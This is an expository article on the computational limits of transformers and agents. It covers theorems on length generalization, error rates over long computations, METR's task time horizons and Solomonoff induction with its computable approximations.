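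Kraus and colleagues describe two other projects with similar restrictions. Kaiying Hou and colleagues proposed "Turing Programs", a trace format that supports length generalization but doesn't allow repeated sequences of tokens, so it can't express every computation. Yu Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, produces models that track rearrangements at greater lengths, but they also needed a vocabulary that grows.

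### Why random training can have probability zero of success

Qiao and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, a transformer with random training has probability zero of simulating certain Turing machines at every length.

Suppose a transformer does the majority task, deciding whether more than half of a string's symbols are a's, by calculating the fraction of a's and answering yes if it exceeds a threshold. The right threshold is 0.5, but training arrives at 0.5003. The model is right on all strings of up to 1,666 symbols. But in a string of 10,000 symbols with 5,001 a's, the fraction is 0.5001, so the model wrongly answers no. Any error in the threshold, however small, causes a mistake at some length. If training draws the threshold from a continuous range, the probability of hitting exactly 0.5 is zero.

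The general theorem has these conditions:

- The machine must be sensitive. For infinitely many inputs, changing a small number of tokens changes the right output. The number may grow with the input length n, but no faster than n^α for some α below 1.
- Training must produce a continuous distribution over the weights, so that no single setting, and no set of settings with zero volume, has positive probability.
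- The number of permitted reasoning traces for an input of length n, written f(n), must grow slowly enough that f(n) · (ln n)^((D−1)/2) / √(n^(1−α)) approaches zero, where D is the number of layers.

Arithmetic, parity and majority all meet the sensitivity condition. For arithmetic, Qiao and colleagues use pairs of expressions such as (((0+0)+0)+1) and (((0+0)+0)\*1), which differ in one symbol but equal 1 and 0. Adding more zeros can make these pairs arbitrarily long.

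Qiao and colleagues call the condition on the weights clearly reasonable, but it doesn't hold for real models. These store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so they have only finitely many possible settings, and a single setting that worked could have positive probability. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem doesn't apply at finite precision, though their separate theorem on fixed precision still rules out arithmetic. The idealised learner of Huang and colleagues can find majority for a similar reason, since it favours weights with few bits and 0.5 needs very few.

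The proof also relies on a constant that the model adds to the score of each token in the vocabulary. Many language models have no such constants, so the proof would need changes to cover them.

The argument depends most on the limit on the number of permitted traces. If two long inputs differ in one token but have different answers, the model's outputs for them must differ somewhere, whichever permitted traces it follows. At the first token where the outputs differ, the model must score one token higher for the first input and another higher for the second, although its scores for the two inputs are almost identical. This forces the difference between the two tokens' constants into a very narrow interval. With f(n) permitted traces for each input, there are up to f(n)² pairs of traces, and each pair gives one interval. If f(n) grows slowly enough, the combined width of these intervals shrinks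 to zero as n grows.

When changing a single token can alter the answer, α is 0, and f(n) has to grow more slowly than √n, which is 1,000 for a million tokens. Qiao and colleagues argue that there need not be many ways to solve a problem. If a model must always do the leftmost available calculation and write it in a fixed format, there is only one way. But a model that can word its reasoning freely has many more. With two acceptable wordings for each of 100 steps, there are 2^100 traces. If the number of traces grows like this, the intervals could cover every possible value, and the proof no longer works.

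Free wording does less to avoid the theorem than this suggests, because a deterministic model writes only one trace for each input. If some computer program could generate all of those traces, the theorem applies to that program's traces with f(n) = 1. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the probabilities of zero for each one still add up to zero. Under the other two conditions, then, a transformer that succeeded at every length would almost certainly have to write traces that no program could reproduce. Weights with infinitely many random digits could allow this, but it isn't what people usually mean by learning a procedure.

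The theorem's "probability zero" matters less in practice than it sounds, because a model counts as a success only if it is correct on every one of infinitely many inputs. The model with the threshold of 0.5003 would count as a failure even if nobody ever gave it more than 1,666 symbols.

### A program interpreter written into the weights

An event of probability zero can still be possible, and someone who sets the weights directly can choose the exact values they need. In March 2026 the company Percepta described a transformer that works as a computer. Tzamos (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* that the model's weights encode an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that programmers can compile C code into. The network has only seven layers, with 18 attention heads in each.

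The model reads the program as tokens and writes out the execution step by step, without calling a tool. To add 3 and 5, it writes separate lines for putting 3 on a stack, putting 5 on the stack, replacing them with 8, and outputting the result. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. The model can't edit what it has written, so to retrieve a stored value it looks back for the latest entry at that address.

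Each attention head compares points in a plane. The entry for address j has the point (2j, −j²), and a search for address i uses the direction (i, 1). (The post leaves out the minus sign, but the method needs it.) The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j equals i. A search for address 5 gives address 5 a score of 25 and addresses 4 and 6 a score of 24. Because the points lie in a plane, a geometric data structure can find the best match without checking them all, in time that grows only with the logarithm of the trace's length.

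Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and correct runs of millions of steps. The largest demonstration, a Sudoku solver compiled from ordinary code, solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. The solver correctly solved every puzzle in the benchmarks Percepta used.

The post is confusing about where the weights came from. It says the model "learns an interpreter", but the next sentence mentions "compilation machinery" that Percepta built to generate the weights. Percepta's public code repository says its software compiles programs directly into transformer weights, so the interpreter was built rather than learned. Its perfect Sudoku score therefore reflects a correct solver and a correct compiler, not generalization from examples.

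Even these weights don't work at every length if the precision is fixed. The scores of neighbouring addresses always differ by 1, while the numbers in the calculation grow with the square of the address. Standard 64-bit arithmetic represents whole numbers exactly only up to about 9 × 10^15, so the method as described becomes unreliable somewhere beyond address 67 million. Tzamos finds that models with such small attention heads can also be trained efficiently, but leaves open how capable they would be at large scale.

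## How reliably models carry out long computations, alone and with tools

A model that has learned a correct procedure still has to carry out every step without a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all T steps right with probability p^T. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

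### The arithmetic of errors

Solving for T gives the number of steps that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

T = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |
| 99.999% | 99% | 69,314 |

If a model makes errors a tenth as often, it can complete a run ten times as long. Raising its accuracy on single steps from 99.9% to 99.99% has this effect, yet adds only 0.09 percentage points to its score. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

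Requiring a higher success rate greatly reduces the number of steps a model can complete. With 99.9% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 693 steps, but for a 99% chance of completing them all, the limit is about 10 steps.

The proofs of universality assume no errors, and the simulations they describe are long. The crossing-off method takes two trillion head moves on million-bit strings, so even a 50% chance of finishing without an error would require an error rate below about one in three trillion steps.

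### Checks, retries and exact tools

The formula also assumes that a single mistake ruins the run, which isn't true if mistakes are caught and corrected. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000 steps, and a checker catches nine out of ten errors and has the model repeat those steps. The rate of uncorrected errors falls to about one per 10,000 steps, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%.

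Repeating the whole run five times also gives a 90% chance that at least one run is correct. Repetition helps only if someone can recognise the correct result, and it works badly for longer computations. At 10,000 steps, an unchecked run succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, while a run with the same checker succeeds 37% of the time.

An exact tool makes a bigger difference. If the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, the model's reliability no longer depends on the number of steps. A model that writes the right program 95% of the time gets the right answer 95% of the time, whether the program runs for a thousand steps or a billion. But a wrong program gives the same wrong answer every time, so running it again doesn't help.

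Calculations like these are too optimistic when errors are not independent. If errors were independent, a majority vote among three attempts at each step would reduce an error rate of one in 1,000 to about three in a million. Yet Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps models could execute, possibly because a model's repeated attempts tend to fail at the same steps.

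METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides clearer evidence of this. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every time on another third, and on the rest, its results varied between attempts. Even with a perfect checker, retries would have raised its success rate only to about two thirds.

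### Following rules step by step

In 2024, a developer published prompt code that made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus act as a Turing machine. The model inferred the machine's rules from tapes of existing runs in the prompt, then computed new sequences correctly. The demonstration attracted attention because each step of a Turing machine has only one correct result, so a plausible continuation isn't enough. Some readers replied that a few lines of ordinary code would do the same job far more efficiently.

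The demonstration was weaker evidence of universality than Schuurmans's check of 29 prompts, which covered runs of any length. When a model writes out a run in its context window, the text it reads changes with every step. So correct runs show that the model is reliable at the lengths tested, but they don't guarantee that the next step will be correct.

Sinha and colleagues measured how models' reliability changes as a run continues. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −30 and "river" is 7, the correct totals after these three words are 12, −18 and −11.

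The models had to give each total without writing out any reasoning, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so the model's accuracy on individual turns must have dropped as the run went on.

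To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as mistakes.

With an error-free record, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so the length of the text itself lowers their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect under this condition. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record, accuracy on turn 100 fell further, including for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a pattern of errors in the record.

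Errors come in clusters because one mistake makes the next more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning before answering didn't have the problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may make it less likely to continue patterns in its input. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may handle each turn independently of the ones before.

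### How many steps fit into one answer

In another version of the task, the model receives many words at once and has to return their sum in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words at which a model was still right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time, couldn't manage more than six. Models that reasoned first did far better:

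| Model | Words summed with at least 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 9,800 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to one in 540. These models date from 2025, so current ones can do at least as well.

A 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues argued that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking", because they eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in those tests started with the correct plan and followed it for many steps before making a mistake. In their own task, the prompt supplies the plan and the models still fail, which supports this explanation. But they designed the task to leave out planning, so it doesn't rule out that models also have trouble making plans.

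A sum is also easier than most long computations. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could add the numbers in any order or in separate groups, whereas each step of a Turing machine depends on the one before.

### Arithmetic with an external memory

Qiao and colleagues proved their theorem about agents and also tested whether an external memory helps real models. They used 1,300 arithmetic expressions, 100 for each of 13 lengths between 1 and 30 operators. An answer counted as correct only if it was the exact whole number or reduced fraction.

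When working alone, a model received the whole expression and could reason in writing before it answered. The agent used the same model in a loop. One call chose which operation to do next, a tool fetched that operator and the two numbers beside it, another call calculated the result, and a second tool wrote the result back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback. In one run, Qiao and colleagues gave the agent the expression 15/5 + 19/3:

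| Round | Expression in memory | Operation chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15/5 + 19/3 | 15/5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 19/3 | 19/3 | 19/3 |
| 3 | 3 + 19/3 | 3 + 19/3 | 28/3 |

In round 2 the division doesn't simplify, so the agent stores 19/3 as a single number.

At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the model alone by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Over all lengths, GLM4.5-air scored 72.92% alone and 83.38% as an agent. Its failures were of different kinds:

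| Cause of failure | Alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |
| Mathematical error | 341 | 126 |
| Total | 352 | 216 |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical errors, 60 came from the wrong order of operations and 66 from wrong arithmetic. The loop removed nearly two thirds of the mathematical errors but added many failures to follow the required format.

On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the model alone, or did worse. Each operator requires two calls, so an expression with 30 operators requires 60. Even if each call were right 99.5% of the time, only 74% of such runs would succeed. A wrong result also stays in memory and corrupts every result calculated from it. The agent does better than the model alone only if splitting up the problem prevents more errors than the extra calls add.

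The design protects the agent from self-conditioning because the call that does the arithmetic receives only two numbers and an operator. Earlier mistakes can still make that input wrong, but the input contains no pattern of errors for the model to continue.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the agent could also write much more. A model alone had at most 1,024 tokens for its whole answer, while the agent had up to 512 tokens per call, or about 30,000 for an expression with 30 operators. Few of the answers GLM4.5-air gave alone failed because they were cut off or badly formatted, so the token limit doesn't directly explain most of its errors. But a fair test of memory would give both systems the same total token budget.

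For GLM4.5-air and Qwen3-8B, Qiao and colleagues also counted an expression as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. Even by this measure, the accuracy of the model alone fell towards zero on long expressions, while the agent remained more accurate.

Two of the three models have only 8 billion parameters, and Qiao and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept. The results show that repeated calls with a simple memory can help a weak model, but not how large the benefit would be for current leading models.

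### Executing a program, writing one and seeing the need for one

A program in an ordinary programming language could evaluate all 1,300 expressions exactly in a fraction of a second. A person with a computer would use one, so it matters which part of the work a test leaves to the model.

A model asked to add 2,000 numbers can do every addition itself, token by token, but its chance of success falls with each step. It can instead write a short program that looks up the words and adds their values. The length of the list then matters little, as long as the program is right and reads the list correctly. To take this approach, the model must first identify the task as a long sum for which its own arithmetic may not be reliable enough. Otherwise it may return a plausible but wrong total even though a Python tool is available.

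The models tested by Sinha and colleagues and by Qiao and colleagues had no interpreter, so the tests measure only how well a model executes steps itself. A poor score is therefore weak evidence about how well a model would do if it could run code. A model may also be good at writing programs on request but not at noticing when it needs one.

Some steps can't be handed over to a program. Sinha and colleagues use the example of an agent that books flights. A program can compare the prices of a thousand flights, but if the choice depends on what passengers wrote in reviews, the model has to judge the reviews for each flight itself. The chance of at least one error then grows with the number of judgements, as it does in other long computations. The model can also choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong input.

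### How long a task agents can now complete

METR tests agents on software tasks that require all of these abilities. In these tests, an agent is a model together with the code that constructs prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the agent's state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a "harness".

METR measures the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from this human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It isn't the time the agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

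In March 2025, the longest 50% time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

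The growth in time horizons is better established than any single estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test then had few very long tasks, and many of those had human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. Tasks added since then partly address this.

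Human times are uncertain because people differ in speed. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

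A 50% success rate is also far below what people expect of a computer. If the success rate followed p^T, with T as the length of the task, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about nine hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

But real tasks don't follow the formula closely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If every minute of human work added the same independent risk of failure, difficulty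 would also rise clearly between 2 and 30 minutes.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the formula doesn't allow for. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### What long tasks reveal about universal computation

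An agent that could write and run programs in early 2025 was already Turing-complete, provided someone kept adding storage. The increase from one hour to 27 hours therefore didn't require a more powerful class of machine. Agents have since become better at finding the right program and correcting it when it fails.

Success on METR's tasks can't establish universality either, because a table of answers could solve any finite set of tasks.

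Hours of human work are also a poor measure of the number of computational steps. One tool call can start a program that executes billions of instructions, and hours of debugging may depend on a few difficult decisions. METR excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many separate parts. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem.

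By this standard, the running sum of Sinha and colleagues isn't a long task, since several people could each add part of the list. Simulating a Turing machine for a million steps generally can't be divided up this way, but a skilled person would write a short simulator and let it run, so METR's method would probably rate it as a task that takes minutes. A model with a horizon of 27 hours may still make a mistake if it has to write out those million steps itself.

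The automatic scoring of most of these tasks also leaves out much of what makes a problem hard. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

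The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which rank highest on its index of general capability. Retries help less with this kind of work than with a calculation, because it is harder to tell which attempt was good.

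## Solomonoff induction: predicting with all programs at once

Finding the right program for a problem is hard partly because many programs fit the same observations but make different predictions about what comes next. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, keeps every program that reproduces the observations so far and combines their predictions, giving more weight to shorter programs. Its supporters regard it as the best possible predictor given unlimited computing power.

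### A prior from coin flips

The method uses a universal Turing machine with separate tapes for its program, its working notes and its output. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and can't change anything it has already printed. Suppose someone fills the program tape by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance that the tape begins with a particular 10-bit program is 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output then begins with the string x:

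M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum includes only programs that need all their bits to produce x. Otherwise it would count the same program again for every string of unused bits added to its end.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, show that the preference for short programs follows from giving every string on the program tape equal weight. Among all strings of 100 bits, 2^90 begin with a given 10-bit program and only 2^82 begin with a given 18-bit program, so the shorter program gets 256 times the weight.

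The shortest program contributes the most to the sum. Its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), and M(x) is roughly 2^−K(x). A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because hardly any such record has a description much shorter than itself.

### Predicting the next bit

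The probability that bit b comes after the string x is a ratio:

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

This is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print b next.

Suppose the first 20 bits are 10101010101010101010. On some machine, a 10-bit program prints alternating 1s and 0s forever, and an 18-bit program does the same for 20 bits and then prints only zeros. Both fit the data. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−18, so the first program has 2^8 = 256 times the weight of the second. The first program prints a 1 next, and the second prints a 0. If these were the only two programs that fit, the probability of a 1 would be 256/257, or about 99.6%.

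Every other program that fits the observed string also contributes to the prediction. One such program might be a 5-bit instruction to copy the rest of the program tape to the output. It needs 25 bits to produce the observed string, so its weight is 1/32,768 of the first program's. The next bit it copies is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so half of its weight goes to each outcome.

If the next bit is a 1, the 18-bit program is ruled out. But a program that alternates for 21 bits and then changes still fits, and there will always be another that changes one step later. Each of these must use bits to specify when it changes. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n ones in a row, the probability of a 0 is about 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. So a 0 is slightly more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter description. Both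 probabilities are tiny, and their sum over all n is finite.

Solomonoff induction allows for noisy data because M is also, up to a constant factor, a weighted mixture of random sources, such as biased coins. Each source μ has weight 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities.

### A limit on the total error

Suppose the data come from a computable source μ, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of each next bit as accurately as anyone likes. Since the mixture contains μ with weight 2^−K(μ), it follows that, leaving out a constant factor,

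M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) · μ(x)

Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on log loss, which is the sum of −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to each bit that occurred. The log loss of M is at most K(μ) bits higher than that of someone who knew the true source from the start. If describing the source takes 100 bits, the excess is at most about 100 bits in total, whether the sequence has a thousand bits or a billion.

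Solomonoff proved a convergence theorem of this kind in 1978. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, state it for the probability that the next bit is 0:

Σ E[(M(0 | x) − μ(0 | x))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + c

The sum runs over every time step, E is the average over the sequences that the source might produce, x is the sequence so far, and c is a constant. Ignoring the constant, the right-hand side is about 35 for a 100-bit source. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so predictions can be that far off at most about 3,500 times on average. Because the total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero with probability 1.

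The theorem doesn't specify when the errors occur. A source may behave simply for a long time and then change, and K(μ) also has to cover the later behaviour. The bound can also be much too pessimistic after some data have been observed. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a source that repeats a picture whose description takes about a million bits. The theorem allows an error of that order. But after one copy of the picture, the rest of the sequence is easy to describe, and a second bound that accounts for the observed data permits very little further error.

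All of this assumes that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this assumption very weak, because every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that it is still an assumption about the world and is hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Schervish, who joked that nature, as far as he knew, doesn't have the computational limits that statisticians have.

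The inequality doesn't require the assumption if μ stands for a competing predictor instead of the true source. It then holds for every sequence, so Solomonoff induction loses at most K(μ) bits more than any computable predictor μ. It can still predict badly, but only on sequences that every computable predictor of low complexity also predicts badly.

### The choice of universal machine

The lengths of 10 and 18 bits in the example hold for one particular machine. Another universal machine could have a built-in instruction for "alternate for 20 bits, then print zeros" and need a longer program to alternate forever. If the two lengths were swapped, the odds would be 256 to 1 in favour of a 0.

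The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. If machine U can run the programs of machine V with the help of an interpreter that is c bits long, then for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

because a program for U can consist of the interpreter followed by V's shortest program. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. The constant doesn't depend on x. With interpreters of 1,000 bits, two machines can differ by at most 0.1% about a string with a complexity of a million bits. For a string of 20 bits the theorem guarantees almost nothing, since a difference of 1,000 bits in length changes a program's weight by a factor of 2^1000.

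Sterkenburg points out that how much the choice of machine matters depends on whether we fix the machines or the string first. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit disappears as the strings get longer. But once a string is fixed, we can find two machines that assign it complexities as far apart as we like.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that the predictions from any two universal machines converge, with probability 1, as data accumulate. But he notes that this convergence gives no reason to predict a 1 rather than a 0 after any particular number of observations.

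Defenders have tried to narrow the choice of universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest using only "natural" machines, those with a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but they concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine and that picking the most natural candidate would be circular. They also suggest putting all existing scientific knowledge before each new problem, so that no sequence is short. *Realism about the external world* (2026) instead counts something as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. This is consistent, but it leaves the theory with no prediction for bit 21 of the example, because for any short sequence someone can choose a machine that favours any given continuation.

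### Why no algorithm can compute the ideal

M(x) depends on which programs ever print x. No algorithm can determine this for every program, for the same reason that no Turing machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol.

An algorithm can still approach M(x) from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds each program's weight to a total once that program prints x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is at any given moment.

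Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals. Suppose that in the example the 18-bit program prints its first 21 bits quickly and the 10-bit program is very slow. An algorithm that has so far found only the 18-bit program puts the probability of a 0 at 100%. When the 10-bit program finally prints its bits, the probability falls to 0.4%, and an even slower 5-bit program could reverse the prediction again. The estimate eventually settles on the right value, but it can move away from it first.

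A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that a cleverer algorithm wouldn't help. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it fails to learn by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most ½. For instance, Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). The estimate starts at ½, so we can choose a 1. It then rises to ⅔, so we choose a 0, which returns it to ½, and we choose a 1 again. Laplace's rule never learns the resulting sequence, 101010…, even though the 10-bit program predicts it perfectly.

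The same construction works against every computable predictor. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. So no computable predictor learns all computable sequences. Since Solomonoff induction does, it can't be computable.

### Limits on length, time and memory

The simplest computable version includes only programs of up to L bits and runs each for at most T steps. Because there are finitely many such programs, an ordinary computer could in principle run them all and add up the weights of those that print x. As L and T increase without limit, this sum approaches the original M. The computation required grows quickly, and at L = 50 there are already about 10^15 programs of the maximum length.

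A fixed time limit is also crude. It treats a program that needs all T steps like one that finishes at once, and it ignores a program that needs T + 1. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length instead:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that print x, of length(p) + log₂ time(p)

Doubling the running time then raises the score by one, as much as adding one bit to the program. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20, while a 15-bit program that takes 8 steps scores 18, which is better. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" applies a similar penalty to M itself.

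A version that limits the length and memory of its programs is computable even with no time limit. A program with a fixed amount of working memory is a finite-state machine, so an algorithm can detect when it is stuck in a loop. But no program in this mixture can do tasks that are beyond finite-state machines, such as comparing two strings of any length. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesize that a mixture limited in memory, or one made of simpler machines, may describe transformers better than full Solomonoff induction does.

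Another option is to restrict the kind of program. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, mixes predictors that use only the last few bits. Each predictor is a tree that determines how many recent bits to use, depending on their values. With up to five bits of context there are 458,330 such trees, and the number roughly squares with each additional bit. The algorithm still calculates their exact weighted mixture efficiently, without going through the trees one by one. It quickly learns that a 0 follows every 1 in the alternating sequence, but no tree in the mixture can predict a switch to zeros after exactly 20 bits.

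### The case for an ideal that nobody can run

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for induction, and wrote that a method is easier to criticise when there is an idealised standard to compare it with. Young and Witbrock compare Solomonoff's method to one that Claude Shannon described for chess in 1950, which works out every possible continuation of the game. No computer can do that, but practical chess programs can be understood as approximations that search some of the continuations and estimate the rest.

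Solomonoff induction is a slightly less well-defined ideal than the complete game tree in chess. The rules of chess determine a single tree, but the ideal predictor differs depending on which universal machine is chosen.

Solomonoff induction is most useful as a standard when someone knows how the data was generated. If a 100-bit program generated a sequence, Solomonoff induction's total log loss on it is at most 100 bits. A predictor whose loss on the same sequence is 5,000 bits has therefore missed at least 4,900 bits of regularity. Nobody knows the shortest program for ordinary text, so we can't calculate how far a predictor falls short of the ideal there.

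Data alone never determine a prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions that map the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Suppose we observe that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) still fit, split equally among the 19 possible values for 0. The obvious guess, that every number goes to itself, fits no better than a cubic formula that sends 0 to 9. A learner therefore has to favour some functions before it sees any data. Past success can't justify the preference, because the same counting argument applies to the step from past problems to the next one. The paper argues that a bias towards short programs is the only known solution, since it does nearly as well as any computable rival.

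Solomonoff induction continues a single sequence, while a language model learns from many separate documents. Joining the documents into one sequence would add spurious information if, for example, they were in alphabetical order. To avoid this, Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts weights on the universal machines and updates these weights after each document. He proves that the result is always another Solomonoff prior, so Solomonoff induction can still serve as the ideal for learning from a dataset.

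### Neth's dilemma

The two main objections to the Solomonoff prior are that it depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders usually answer the first by saying that the predictions converge in the long run, and the second by saying that we can approximate the prior. Neth argues that they can't use both replies at once.

The convergence theorem requires two predictors to assign probability zero to the same events. Any two Solomonoff priors meet this requirement because each gives at least some fixed fraction of the weight that the other gives. Computable approximations may not meet it, since Putnam's argument shows that each one assigns probability zero to some infinite computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between approximations.

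Neth illustrates this with two simple predictors. One always gives the next bit a probability of ½ of being 0, and the other always gives it a probability of 1. After a million zeros, their predictions differ as much as they did at the start. Neither is a serious approximation of Solomonoff induction, but they show what can happen without the guarantee. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that shared evidence can drive such predictors towards maximal disagreement.

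If we accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, they will all exclude some computable sequences from the start. This conflicts with the method's aim of assuming nothing beyond computability.

An anonymous referee suggested another reply, that the approximations are only tools for estimating an agent's real, incomputable probabilities. Neth doubts that a person or an AI system can have such probabilities, because a physical system can presumably represent and act on only a computable prior.

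The dilemma concerns guarantees, so it does not determine how often sensible approximations would disagree in practice. Two bounded versions built on similar programming languages might make almost the same predictions on most data that people care about. But that agreement would come from the similarity of the languages rather than from the convergence theorem.

### Whether "approximating the ideal" means anything

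Sterkenburg goes further than Neth and concludes that there is no universal method of prediction to approximate. A universal method would have to learn every computable pattern and be usable. Someone using Solomonoff induction has to decide when to stop improving the estimate and act on it. If a program can make that decision, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program can make it, it is hard to see how the user could.

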